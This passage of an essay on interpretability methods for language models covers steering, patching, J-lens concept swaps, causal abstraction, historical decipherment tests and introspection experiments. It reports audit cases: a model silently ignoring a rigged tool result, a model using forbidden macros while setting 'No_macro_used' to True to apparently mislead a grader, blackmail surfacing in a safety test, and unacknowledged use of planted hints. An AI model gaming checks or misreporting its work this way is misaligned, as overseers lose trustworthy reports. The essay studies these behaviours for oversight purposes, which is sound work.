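However, Opus always gave odd numbers when there was no reward rule, so an edit that erased the reward would have the same effect as one that turned it into a penalty. A random direction is a weak control for this, because in a space of thousands of dimensions it hardly overlaps with any particular direction the model uses (typically about 1/√4,096, or 1.6%, with 4,096 dimensions). A harder test would start with a rule that penalises even numbers and change "penalty" to "reward". If Opus then gave even numbers against the user's request, a loss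 of information could hardly explain it.

The behaviour was also fragile. The size of the reward greatly affected how often Opus gave even numbers, and the team reports that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

Successful steering is also consistent with Denamganaï's finding that changing one claim in a description barely moves the reconstruction. The formula discards the length of Δ, so a tiny difference between two reconstructions can become a large push. The experiment shows how the model behaves when pushed that hard in that direction.

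### Numbers held in latent steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe traced numbers in latent steps to particular calculations, but didn't show that later steps used those numbers. Other researchers used patching to test whether later steps did so in a similar CODI model, also with six latent steps.

In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 others. The expected steps are 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed the 8 in the third latent vector and the 16 in the fifth. Across 1,000 problems, these intermediate values had a high probability even when the model's final answer was wrong.

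The researchers then replaced one latent vector at a time with an average taken from other problems. Replacing the third or fifth vector clearly lowered the model's accuracy when those problems had different intermediate values, but accuracy didn't change when the values were the same. The lack of change is good evidence for the reading because the reading predicts it. If the third vector stores an 8, replacing it with an average from other problems where it also stores an 8 should make no difference.

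At the other positions, neither replacement had any effect, and even random vectors did no harm after the fifth position. This lack of effect is harder to interpret, because a position might still do something that all these problems have in common. Makelov and colleagues also mention that some models have backup components, which become active only when researchers disable another part. With such backups, a patch can leave the answer unchanged even though the model normally uses what the patch removed.

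Replacing the fifth vector with one that held a different number sometimes changed the answer to the one the new number implied. This happened much more often than with a random vector, but not very often. The prompt still contained the original numbers, and the model could work out part of the answer from them directly.

To remove this second source, the researchers averaged the prompt's activations over 50 versions of each problem with different numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors raised its accuracy to about 20%, compared with about 55% normally. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, but vectors with different values didn't help. So the model does use those two numbers. However, the model was small and was trained on written reasoning at the same time, and every test problem had exactly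 two intermediate steps.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) reports the most extensive set of interventions so far. It studies several Claude models with a decoder called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which refines the logit lens by correcting for differences in format between layers.

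To make this correction, they measured how a small change to the activation at each layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to get a matrix, *J*, for each layer. The J-lens multiplies an activation by *J* and then applies the model's own final step to produce a ranked list of tokens. It also gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at every layer, roughly the direction that makes the model more likely to say that token at some point. The "J-space" is the set of activations that combine a small number of these directions, usually 25 at most.

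Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and reason with. Readers can judge the interventions without accepting that comparison.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, leaving everything else the same, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. For example, if the "spider" and "ant" directions were the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, the swap would turn an activation of (5, 1, 2) into (1, 5, 2).

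The researchers tried the swap on 50 questions of this kind, choosing replacements at random from the same category. It produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. As with "penalty", the researchers hadn't inserted the answer itself, but the direction for "spider" might contain a little of the direction for "8". To check, they also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model represented "spider" before "8".

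They also tested whether these directions matter more than others. For 90 questions, they found a direction for the intermediate concept without using the J-lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when they held the J-space part at its normal value. This is another reason to be cautious about the FVE, because a description could rebuild most of an activation and still leave out the small part that determines the answer.

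Changing a concept should also have the right effect on different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 at double strength. They failed mostly when the original concept was weak in the J-lens.

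The Spanish experiment shows that a model can use a pattern for one task but not another, even when the pattern is present in both. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage with a question and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations at the question. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, and it could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks, so the model must have used some other representation of the language to write the continuation.

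### Outside checks on the J-space

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call the swaps an experiment that neuroscientists would like to run but cannot yet. They also recall earlier evidence that when a language model explains how it added two numbers, its explanation has little to do with how it got the result. What a model can report may therefore be a poor guide to its more automatic processes.

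Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the patching paper with Makelov, tried to repeat the work on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda finds the main claims convincing and reports that several results replicated. The poetry and arithmetic experiments did not replicate, perhaps because of mistakes in the attempt or because Qwen is a weaker model.

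Questions with an intermediate step are the most important case. On Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne. It might add a general direction for French things to one for capital cities and get Paris without first identifying France. Swapping "France" for "China" could then change the answer even though the model never took the intermediate step. In the Claude models, the intermediate swap takes effect earlier, which is evidence against this explanation. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to show the difference. That is plausible, but the best evidence still comes from models whose weights outsiders don't have.

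Someone else found that the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token at nearly every layer of two small GPT-2 models. This matters less for the swaps, since the test didn't include any, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

Nanda is also less convinced by interventions on longer answers. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that removing directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" could bring out bad behaviour in a safety test. The removal may have weakened the model's internal representation of the situation as a test. But it may also have made the model less likely to write such words, which would affect the rest of its answer. Nanda still expects that the weakened representation caused part of the effect, because the unaltered model didn't attempt blackmail even when it wrote nothing about a test.

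In a looped model, an edit may have no effect because it was lost between loops. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated eleven kinds of intervention on three models, and the interventions that succeeded differed from model to model. The models' own content persisted from one loop to the next, but an edit made in the coordinates of one loop's lens did not.

### Patches that open a new pathway

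Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can succeed even when the model does not use the patched direction. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. For an input *x*, its three internal units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals *x*.

The first unit changes with the input, but the output ignores it. The second unit could affect the output, but it is always 0. Only the third does the copying. Now suppose a researcher patches along a direction halfway between the first two units, *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, copying from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1:

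(1, 0, 1) → (1, 0, 1) + (5/√2 − 1/√2)*v* = (3, 2, 1).

The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The patch seems to show that this direction carries the input, but the third unit still holds the original 1. The patch took the difference from a unit that the output ignores and added part of it to a unit that is normally zero. Erasing the direction would also be misleading. With input 1, the units would become (0.5, −0.5, 1) and the output would fall to 0, as if the researcher had removed something essential.

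The team found similar cases in GPT-2. After text like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They found a direction that seemed to encode which name came first, but it was in a layer component that contributes very little to this task. They found another direction elsewhere that does encode the order, and confirmed its role with further experiments. The same effect may explain why researchers can sometimes "edit" a fact in a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

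In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues had repeated the patch using only the part of the direction that the next weights can read, and counted the direction as illusory if the effect became much smaller. But the third unit in the toy network, which everyone agrees does the copying, fails this test. The part of its direction that the output weights can read is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

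Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. The patches in the suspect component produced the expected name in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 normally gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They considered this a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had used a different measure, which compared the model's scores for the two names and could detect changes too small to alter its answer.

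The reply undermines the test for illusions and raises fair doubts about how strong the effect was in GPT-2. But in the toy network, the patch still works through a unit that is inactive for every possible input. The patch is therefore misleading about how that network normally gets its answer, whether or not we call it an illusion.

A useful check is to patch the whole component as well as the direction inside it. Copying both of the first two units in the toy network gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. In GPT-2, the direction was suspicious because the component as a whole contributed little. The direction could still be genuine if the component contains two real signals that normally cancel and patching along one direction separates them. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but find it unlikely in as many layers as their results would require.

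### Matching a network to any algorithm

Researchers can also use interventions to test whether a network runs a whole algorithm, as Méloux and colleagues did with XOR. In this approach, called causal abstraction, researchers choose a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. They then measure interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of interventions for which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

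The result depends on which maps researchers allow between the network and the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm.

In the arithmetic example, suppose the model solves "(3 + 4) × 5 =" by adding 15 and 20, but a researcher claims that it adds 3 and 4 first. A complex map could recover the 3 and the 4 from the activation, add them itself and output 7. When the researcher changes the 7 to a 9, the map could supply the activation from "(4 + 5) × 5 =". The model would then answer 45, as the researcher's algorithm predicts, even though it never computes the sum in brackets.

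Most researchers avoid this by using linear maps, in which each variable corresponds to one or a few directions. That restriction assumes that models store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because, without such an assumption, researchers have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow for a better match.

An NLA is an extremely complex map made of two language models. In principle, its reconstructor could turn an edited description into an activation that produces the expected behaviour even if the original description was wrong. The penalty experiment is partly protected against this because the NLA's training rewarded accurate reconstructions and never rewarded changes in Opus's answers. A map fitted to make the interventions succeed would lack this protection.

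The J-lens is much more restricted. Each token has one direction per layer, and Gurnee and colleagues calculated these directions from ordinary text before trying any swaps. They also used the same swap of "France" for "China" on every question, so they couldn't adjust it to produce each answer. If researchers do fit a map to interventions, they should test it on new problems and also try fitting a map to an algorithm that the model isn't running. They can repeat the fitting on a copy of the network with random weights. A similar score with the wrong algorithm or the random weights would suggest that the score comes from the map rather than from what the model has learned.

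Restrictions can also make a correct reading fail this test. Swapping number words in the J-space mostly didn't work, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The model may do arithmetic on small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent those numbers along different directions from those the lens assigns to the words.

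## Agreement between independent readers and methods

An intervention test can fail a correct reading or pass a wrong one, so researchers often apply a second method to the same activation and check whether the two methods agree. In 1857 the Royal Asiatic Society used agreement to test the decipherment of Assyrian cuneiform by having four scholars translate the same inscription independently. Their translations were very similar, but all four misread the name of one country in almost the same way, and comparing the translations could not have revealed that error.

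### Four sealed translations

Edward Hincks, an Irish clergyman, and Henry Rawlinson, an army officer, had worked out values for many of the signs, but many people doubted those values. In their system one sign could stand for several syllables, which looked like the kind of freedom that let Newbold find messages anywhere.

Rival systems for reading cuneiform gave very different results. In a letter that the Talbot Project has put online, William Henry Fox Talbot, a photography pioneer who also studied cuneiform, compared two translations of one phrase. Rawlinson took the phrase to mean that King Darius speaks. Charles Forster thought it described "a cut-short man engraving many captives fastened by a single rope", and another correspondent preferred Forster's system.

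In March 1857 Talbot sent the Society a sealed translation of an inscription of Tiglath-Pileser I, who ruled Assyria around 1100 BC. Rawlinson was about to publish his own version, and Talbot expected sceptics to attribute any later agreement to Rawlinson's authority. At Rawlinson's suggestion, the Society asked him, Hincks and the Assyriologist Julius Oppert for sealed translations too. In May the historian George Grote, the Dean of St Paul's and the Egyptologist Gardner Wilkinson opened the packets. Rawlinson and Talbot had translated nearly all of the inscription's 54 paragraphs, Hincks 28 and Oppert 21.

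The translators agreed on the main events, such as the king's campaigns and temple building. Three of them translated a list of 39 countries, and Horace Wilson, the Society's president, counted at most three names that really differed. All four wrote that the king defeated 20,000 men under five kings, but this agreement is less impressive because the scribes wrote the numbers in numerals rather than words.

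The translators did worse with rare words. In the passage where the king clears a road through the mountains, Rawlinson wrote "carts of iron" and Hincks "shovels of wood". Oracc's *Tiglath-pileser I 01*, a modern online edition of the inscription, has copper picks. But Wilkinson noticed that where the versions differed, the translators had often marked the passage as doubtful.

The modern edition also shows which names they got right:

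| | Rawlinson | Talbot | Hincks | Oppert | Modern reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lands held by the five kings | Alza, Purukhuz | Alzi, Burulizinash | Alji, Puruluji | Alzi, Burupzi | Alzi, Purulumzi |
| Storm god | Vul | Yem | Iv | Ao | Adad |
| Invaded country | Comukha | Kummikhi | Qummukh | Dummukh | Katmuḫi |

The scribe wrote the storm god's name with a symbol that doesn't spell its sound. The translators could tell from the context what kind of god it was, but they had to guess the name, and their four different guesses clearly showed that the name was uncertain. Their readings of the first syllable of Katmuḫi were too similar to reveal any uncertainty.

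Readers had the opposite problem with a royal title, agreeing on the sounds but not on the meaning. Rawlinson took *la shanan*, which means "unrivalled", to be the name of a place that Tiglath-Pileser ruled. Talbot took nearly the same sounds to be the word for "tongues" and translated the title as king of people who spoke various languages.

### What the four had in common

The translators were independent in that they didn't confer, but they shared much of their method. Talbot and Oppert had adopted sign values that Hincks and Rawlinson had proposed, and Wilson thought this partly explained the agreement on the 39 countries. Three of the four also used the same printed copy of the text, which Rawlinson had supervised. Rawlinson's and Hincks's versions were the closest to each other. They had studied cuneiform the longest, so the similarity could be due to their skill, their influence on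 each other, or both.

The test still answered the main objection. If the signs had allowed a reader to choose almost any meaning, four people working separately would have produced four different readings. The system therefore met the Friedmans' requirement that separate readers get the same message.

The four translators' agreement was weaker evidence that the sign values were correct, because they would also have agreed if they had all strictly applied the same wrong table. A wrong table would probably not have produced a coherent royal history, but that argument depends on what the text says and would work with a single translator.

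Grote and the Dean explicitly gave no opinion on how the sign values had been discovered, but Wilson thought the test had established the values "almost definitively". The British Library (2014) states that the panel found the decipherment valid, which fits Wilson's report better than Grote and the Dean's. Torres Torres says the Society officially accepted the decipherment on 29 May 1857, which is the date on Grote and the Dean's report.

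### What shared errors do to the odds

Suppose two methods each get 20% of readings wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If each is wrong with probability *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, the general formula is

P(both wrong) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

A correlation (ρ) of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the methods always fail together. With *p* = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both methods are wrong is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12% of cases, which is three times the 4% for unrelated errors.

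When two methods are both wrong, they do the most harm if they give the same wrong reading, because the researcher then sees agreement. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same. If each method is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so an answer they agree on is right 64/68 = 94% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 12%, so a shared answer is right 86% of the time, which is only slightly better than using one method.

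Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible answers. Suppose a test has 20 possible secret words, and two independent methods are each right 80% of the time, with their wrong guesses spread evenly over the other 19 words. They would give the same wrong word in only 0.04/19 = 0.2% of cases, and a word they agreed on would be right 99.7% of the time. But if both methods tend to answer "book" when they fail, that figure falls to 94%, or to 86% if they also tend to fail on the same cases.

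Adding more methods may not help if they share a flaw. For example, two methods' errors could have a correlation of 0.5 because a flaw in a shared source makes both wrong in one case in nine, and each errs independently in 10% of the remaining cases. Each method would then be wrong 20% of the time. Ten methods with this flaw would all be wrong in about 11% of cases, while ten fully independent methods with the same 20% error rate would all be wrong in about one case in ten million.

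Unanimity can even be a bad sign. On a yes-or-no question, a unanimous answer from the ten flawed methods would be right only 74% of the time, less often than an answer from one of them alone. Whenever the shared flaw takes effect, all ten give the same wrong answer, but they agree on the right answer only if none of them makes an ordinary mistake.

### Checking readings of Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using an NLA to generate ideas about a model's behaviour and then testing those ideas with other methods. They did this while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, after automated tests showed that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools.

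In one case, a user gave Opus an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that number instead of the tool's result.

The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active SAE feature contributed to a particular output. The estimate comes from calculating how a small change in one feature would affect the others and the final answer. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while Opus read the problem, and one for "ends in 92" was active at the tool's result. Both contributed to the answer, but the feature for 91 contributed more.

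This agreement is good evidence because the graph doesn't use the verbalizer and estimates causes instead of describing an activation. The graph also improves on the NLA's account by showing that the tool's result did have some effect on Opus.

The NLA's descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Opus had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. That is plausible, but the graph's evidence is about the arithmetic and doesn't test this conclusion. An overseer would care more about the deception than about the arithmetic.

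The team also compared the NLA's descriptions with SAE features more generally and found strong agreement, but the descriptions are usually more specific than the features. A feature for Korean history would fit both a true statement about the Joseon dynasty and a false one about a king the text never mentions. This agreement therefore does little to identify the false details that are common in NLA descriptions.

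### Evidence from outside the decoders

The best confirmation in the audit came from the training data, where the researchers found the mismatched prompts and replies they suspected had made Opus switch languages. This is stronger evidence than a second decoder could have provided, because two decoders can make the same mistake. No decoder produced the training examples, and people can check them without interpreting an activation. The prediction could also have failed, since the data might have contained no mismatched pairs. But a large dataset can contain odd examples of almost any kind, so a stricter test would be to remove the pairs, retrain the model and see whether it stops switching languages.

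The discovery supports the researchers' explanation of the behaviour more strongly than it supports every detail of the NLA's descriptions. According to those descriptions, Opus suspected that the user was really a native Russian speaker. But training on mismatched pairs could also have taught Opus to answer in Russian after certain cues, without representing anything about the user.

In the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro even though its instructions forbade macros, and it defined a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The NLA described this as a trick to mislead a grader. The false variable is outside evidence for that reading because it is hard to explain innocently, but it doesn't show that the model was thinking about a grader when it wrote the line.

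### What decoders share

Decoders that look like separate methods often have parts in common, and each common part can lead them to the same mistake:

| What they share | Example | Possible joint mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Both halves of an NLA, and typically an activation oracle, start as copies of the target | Both decoders fill gaps with the same background knowledge |
| Training text | Developers train many decoders on general web text | Both describe an unusual state as something familiar |
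| Written examples | Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries for the NLA's warm start, and language models write many SAE labels | Both repeat the same guesses about what a model represents |
| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the claims in NLA descriptions | The judge accepts the same plausible error from both |
| Researcher | One team chooses the layer and decides what counts as a match | Both searches stop at the expected answer |

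Zhang and Turner's two NLAs contradicted each other, though they differed only in the summaries used for their warm start. If both had started from Claude's normal summaries, they would probably have agreed much more, but some of that agreement would have come from Claude.

### Training a model to match other methods

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained "explainer" models to answer questions about a target model, Llama 3.1 8B, using other interpretability methods as the answer key. For questions about what kind of text activates a given direction, the key was a collection of published SAE labels. For questions about how the target's output would change if researchers patched an activation or deleted part of the prompt, the researchers ran the experiment and recorded the result.

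Their hypothesis was that a model trained to explain its own computations would do so more accurately than other models trained for the same job. These are some of the results for describing directions, with 100 as the maximum:

| Explainer | Match with published SAE labels | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (same model as the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (a close relative) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
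| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with a pretrained converter | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| No explainer, label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The score in the last column measures how well a description predicts where in a text the direction will be active.

The target explained itself better than the much larger Llama or Qwen did. But its close relative did equally well, so the advantage doesn't require special self-knowledge. A likelier explanation is that related models store information in similar formats. The converter trained to translate the target's activations into the larger model's format removed much of that model's disadvantage. Li, Guo and colleagues also found that explainers did better the more they resembled the target.

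The SAE labels are a poor standard for judging an explainer trained on them, because the explainer learns their mistakes too. When the researchers scored descriptions of SAE features by how well the descriptions predicted activity, the explainer's scored 45.1 and the published labels scored 43.3. This comparison isn't independent either, because the model that made the predictions had learned from labels in the same public database.

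The patching and deletion questions have a better answer key, because it records what the target actually did. The researchers found that the target also had an advantage in explaining itself on these questions. An explainer might still guess some answers from the text alone, for example that deleting "Hint: B" will change the target's choice. Comparing the explainer with an equally trained one built from another model helps control for this.

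### Asking the model itself

If a model could report its own internal states accurately, people could compare its reports with a decoder's readings. But models' ordinary explanations are not reliable enough for this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted hints in prompts. The models used the hints but acknowledged this in their written reasoning only a minority of the time. In another experiment, a model's judgements about grammar matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

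A model's true report of its internal states and a confabulation can look the same in conversation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey therefore tested reports against a known answer by adding the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations while it was running. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one, without hinting at what the thought was. When the pattern represented text in capital letters, one model reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept".

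The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026) reports no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so the actual rate is probably below 3%. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

Naming an injected concept is weaker evidence than detecting the injection, because adding a concept's pattern makes a model more likely to write that word whatever the question is. For example, steering towards "mouse" made Opus more likely to write "mouse". In March 2026, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald tested both abilities with 821 concepts on two large open models. According to 商傳媒's *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Qwen3 235B detected up to 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B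 up to 31.7%, with no false alarms. The models' ability to detect an injection was distinct from their ability to name the concept, and some correct names could have come from the tendency to mention whatever was injected. A follow-up by Lindsey and colleagues also found that the two abilities seem to rely on separate processes.

A model's denial isn't reliable either. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied noticing anything, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI models might introspect, sensitivity to the injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with very few extra false alarms. A decoder could therefore be right about a state that the model denies having.

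### Introspection or a sense that something is odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel of New York University argued in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026) that these experiments do not establish introspection. They set two conditions. The model's report has to depend on information in its internal states that nobody could get from the input. The model also has to represent something about those states, such as "my normal state has been altered", and not merely react to them. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation became unusually large would detect many injections without meeting the second condition.

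Injected concepts meet the requirement about the input. But in Lindsey's design every unusual trial was also an injection, so a model could succeed just by detecting that something was odd. The critics added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not change its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had detected real injections, often reported an injection in these trials too.

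That test was a little unfair to the models, because they could answer only "injection" or "nothing unusual". The critics then added an option to report a manipulated prompt. Llama still performed near chance and tended to choose "injection", while Qwen tended to report no manipulation.

They also re-examined experiments in which models had predicted labels derived from their own activations. In one, the label recorded how strongly the model held on to a known fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt said it was Rome. Simple classifiers that received only the two names predicted the labels at least as well as the models did, so these experiments fail even the requirement about the input.

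Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection, and they couldn't test the Claude models from Lindsey's experiment. In *LLM Introspection* (2026), Derek Shiller of the research group Eleos AI reran a year's worth of these experiments on many models and came to a similar view. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that companies whose models outsiders cannot inspect now have to show that those models are different.

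Someone checking a decoder may not need to settle whether a model's accurate report counts as introspection. The more practical problem is that a model that can detect an injected concept as an intrusion might still be unable to describe a state it computed normally. Its report would also be a poor independent check on a verbalizer that started as a copy of the model, because the two could share the same mistaken associations.

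## Internal states that no human word fits

Every test so far has compared a reading with something people can already put into words, such as a secret word or a step in a sum. But a model may use a distinction that no human language has a word for. A decoder that writes English will still produce an English phrase for it, and readers may not notice that the phrase is only the closest match.

### Sounds without a language

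Scholars of Linear A, the older Cretan script from which scribes developed Linear B, have a similar problem. The script is still undeciphered, according to SigLA, an online database of Linear A inscriptions last updated in June 2026 or later. Yet people can read much of it aloud, because about 64 of the 89 Linear B signs have counterparts in Linear A. Reading those counterparts with their Linear B sounds produces words such as *su-ki-ri-ta*, a place name that also occurs in Linear B.

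Steele and Meißner, in *From Linear B to Linear A*, acknowledge that there is "very little check on the results". Nobody understands the language the sounds spell, so when a word makes no sense, the sounds may be wrong or the language may just be unfamiliar.

There is still a good case that Ventris's sound values for Linear B are roughly right for Linear A. The Cypriot syllabary, which reached Cyprus by a separate route, has eleven signs that clearly share their shapes and approximate sounds with Linear B. In 1974 David Packard ran what amounts to a null control, making nine false decipherments by assigning the sounds at random. Ventris's values produced five times as many matches between Linear A and words on the Linear B tablets from Knossos as the false decipherments did on average. On tablets from the mainland, where Cretan names should be rarer, his values did no better than the false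 ones. Nine null runs can't give a permutation p-value below 0.10, but a fivefold difference is more persuasive than a ranking alone.

Carian shows the risk of assuming that borrowed signs keep their sounds. The Carians, who lived in what is now south-western Turkey, probably borrowed their alphabet from the Greeks, but only the letters for *a*, *o*, *s* and *u* kept their Greek sounds. Scholars needed bilingual evidence to find the rest. Steele and Meißner think Linear A is a safer case because palace administrators passed the script on as a whole system. The logit lens carries a similar risk because it reads a model's middle layers using the last layer's mapping to tokens.

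Even in Linear B, nearly one-sixth of the signs still have uncertain or unknown sounds, many of them because too few examples survive, according to Judson's *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*. In transcriptions, scholars write an asterisk and the sign's number in place of the sound, so one name appears as \*49-sa-ro. They put a dot under a sign they can't read clearly and square brackets around text they have restored. This lets readers see how secure each part of a word is. A verbalizer's sentence has no such marks, so its guesses look the same as its well-supported claims.

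### Rabbits and rabbit parts

More inscriptions would help with Linear A, but the philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that no amount of evidence would settle some questions of translation. In Quine's example, a linguist visits people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life", because these are present whenever a rabbit is.

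Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this "gavagai" is the same as that one, but the question relies on a word in the speakers' language that also has to be translated. If "gavagai" is translated as "rabbit", that word can be translated as "is the same as". If "gavagai" is translated as "rabbit part", the word can be translated as "belongs to the same animal as". With enough adjustments of this kind, both translations fit everything the speakers would ever say or agree to. Quine concluded that there is no further fact about which is right.

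Noam Chomsky replied that scientists are always in this position, since more than one theory fits any set of data, and nobody infers that physics has no facts. Quine thought translation was different, because even someone who knew all the physical facts would still have to choose between the two translations. David Lewis was more optimistic. As Chalmers (2025) recounts in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Lewis imagined knowing everything physical about a man called Karl and working out from it what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis was confident, though he gave little argument, that if the known constraints allowed two perfect solutions, that would only prove that we hadn't found all the constraints.

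Gareth Evans's reply is more useful because it suggests testing a translation against how the word combines with others. Speakers presumably wouldn't say "white gavagai" of a brown rabbit with a white foot, even though the foot is a white rabbit part. A defender of "rabbit part" could translate the speakers' word for "white" as "part of a white animal", but that wouldn't work when they use the same word for a stone. Translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" explains all these uses with one simple rule, while "rabbit part" keeps needing special rules.

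Researchers can run something like Evans's test inside a model. Gurnee and colleagues in effect did this when they tried the same swap of "France" for "China" on several questions. A correct reading of the "France" pattern has to explain all the answers, so each new question could rule out a wrong reading. Quine's linguist could only observe and ask questions, but a researcher can also change the state and so distinguish any two readings that predict different effects.

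Some rival readings can't be distinguished by any such experiment. Suppose someone reads a pattern as "place where there is a rabbit" instead of "rabbit", and reinterprets everything else to match, so that "runs" becomes "is a place where something is running". The computation is the same under both readings, so changing an activation can't show which one is correct. This ambiguity is acceptable to an overseer because both readings predict the same behaviour in every situation.

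Linguists in the field seldom worry that a word they translate as "rabbit" might really mean "rabbit parts", because they can assume that the speakers, like themselves, talk mostly about whole objects. That assumption is much less safe with a model, because it doesn't necessarily divide up the world as people do, even though its training text comes from them.

### Beliefs, goals and sentences that nearly fit

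Many decoders look for concepts, but Chalmers argues that overseers need to know about propositional attitudes. These consist of an attitude, such as believing or wanting, and a proposition, such as "it is raining". If the patterns for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or a rule against it. The attitude matters too, since a model that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war.

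Chalmers proposes a "thought log", a system that would record a model's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, an entry might list its goal of winning the game and its judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win. Some philosophers object that only things with minds can have beliefs. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using a broader notion, on which even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching a target temperature.

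Theories of what makes a state represent something mostly appeal to information, use or both. A state represents cats under the information criterion if it reliably occurs when cats are present, and probes test for this. It represents cats under the use criterion if it leads to behaviour directed at cats, which interventions test. Chalmers notes that neither criterion seems to be enough alone, since information works poorly for abstract ideas like democracy and use is often compatible with several answers about what a state represents.

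The two criteria agree in a model trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers could use probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the pattern for a black piece on one square into the pattern for a white piece, the model's moves suited the altered board. It is therefore reasonable to say that the model represents a black piece on that square.

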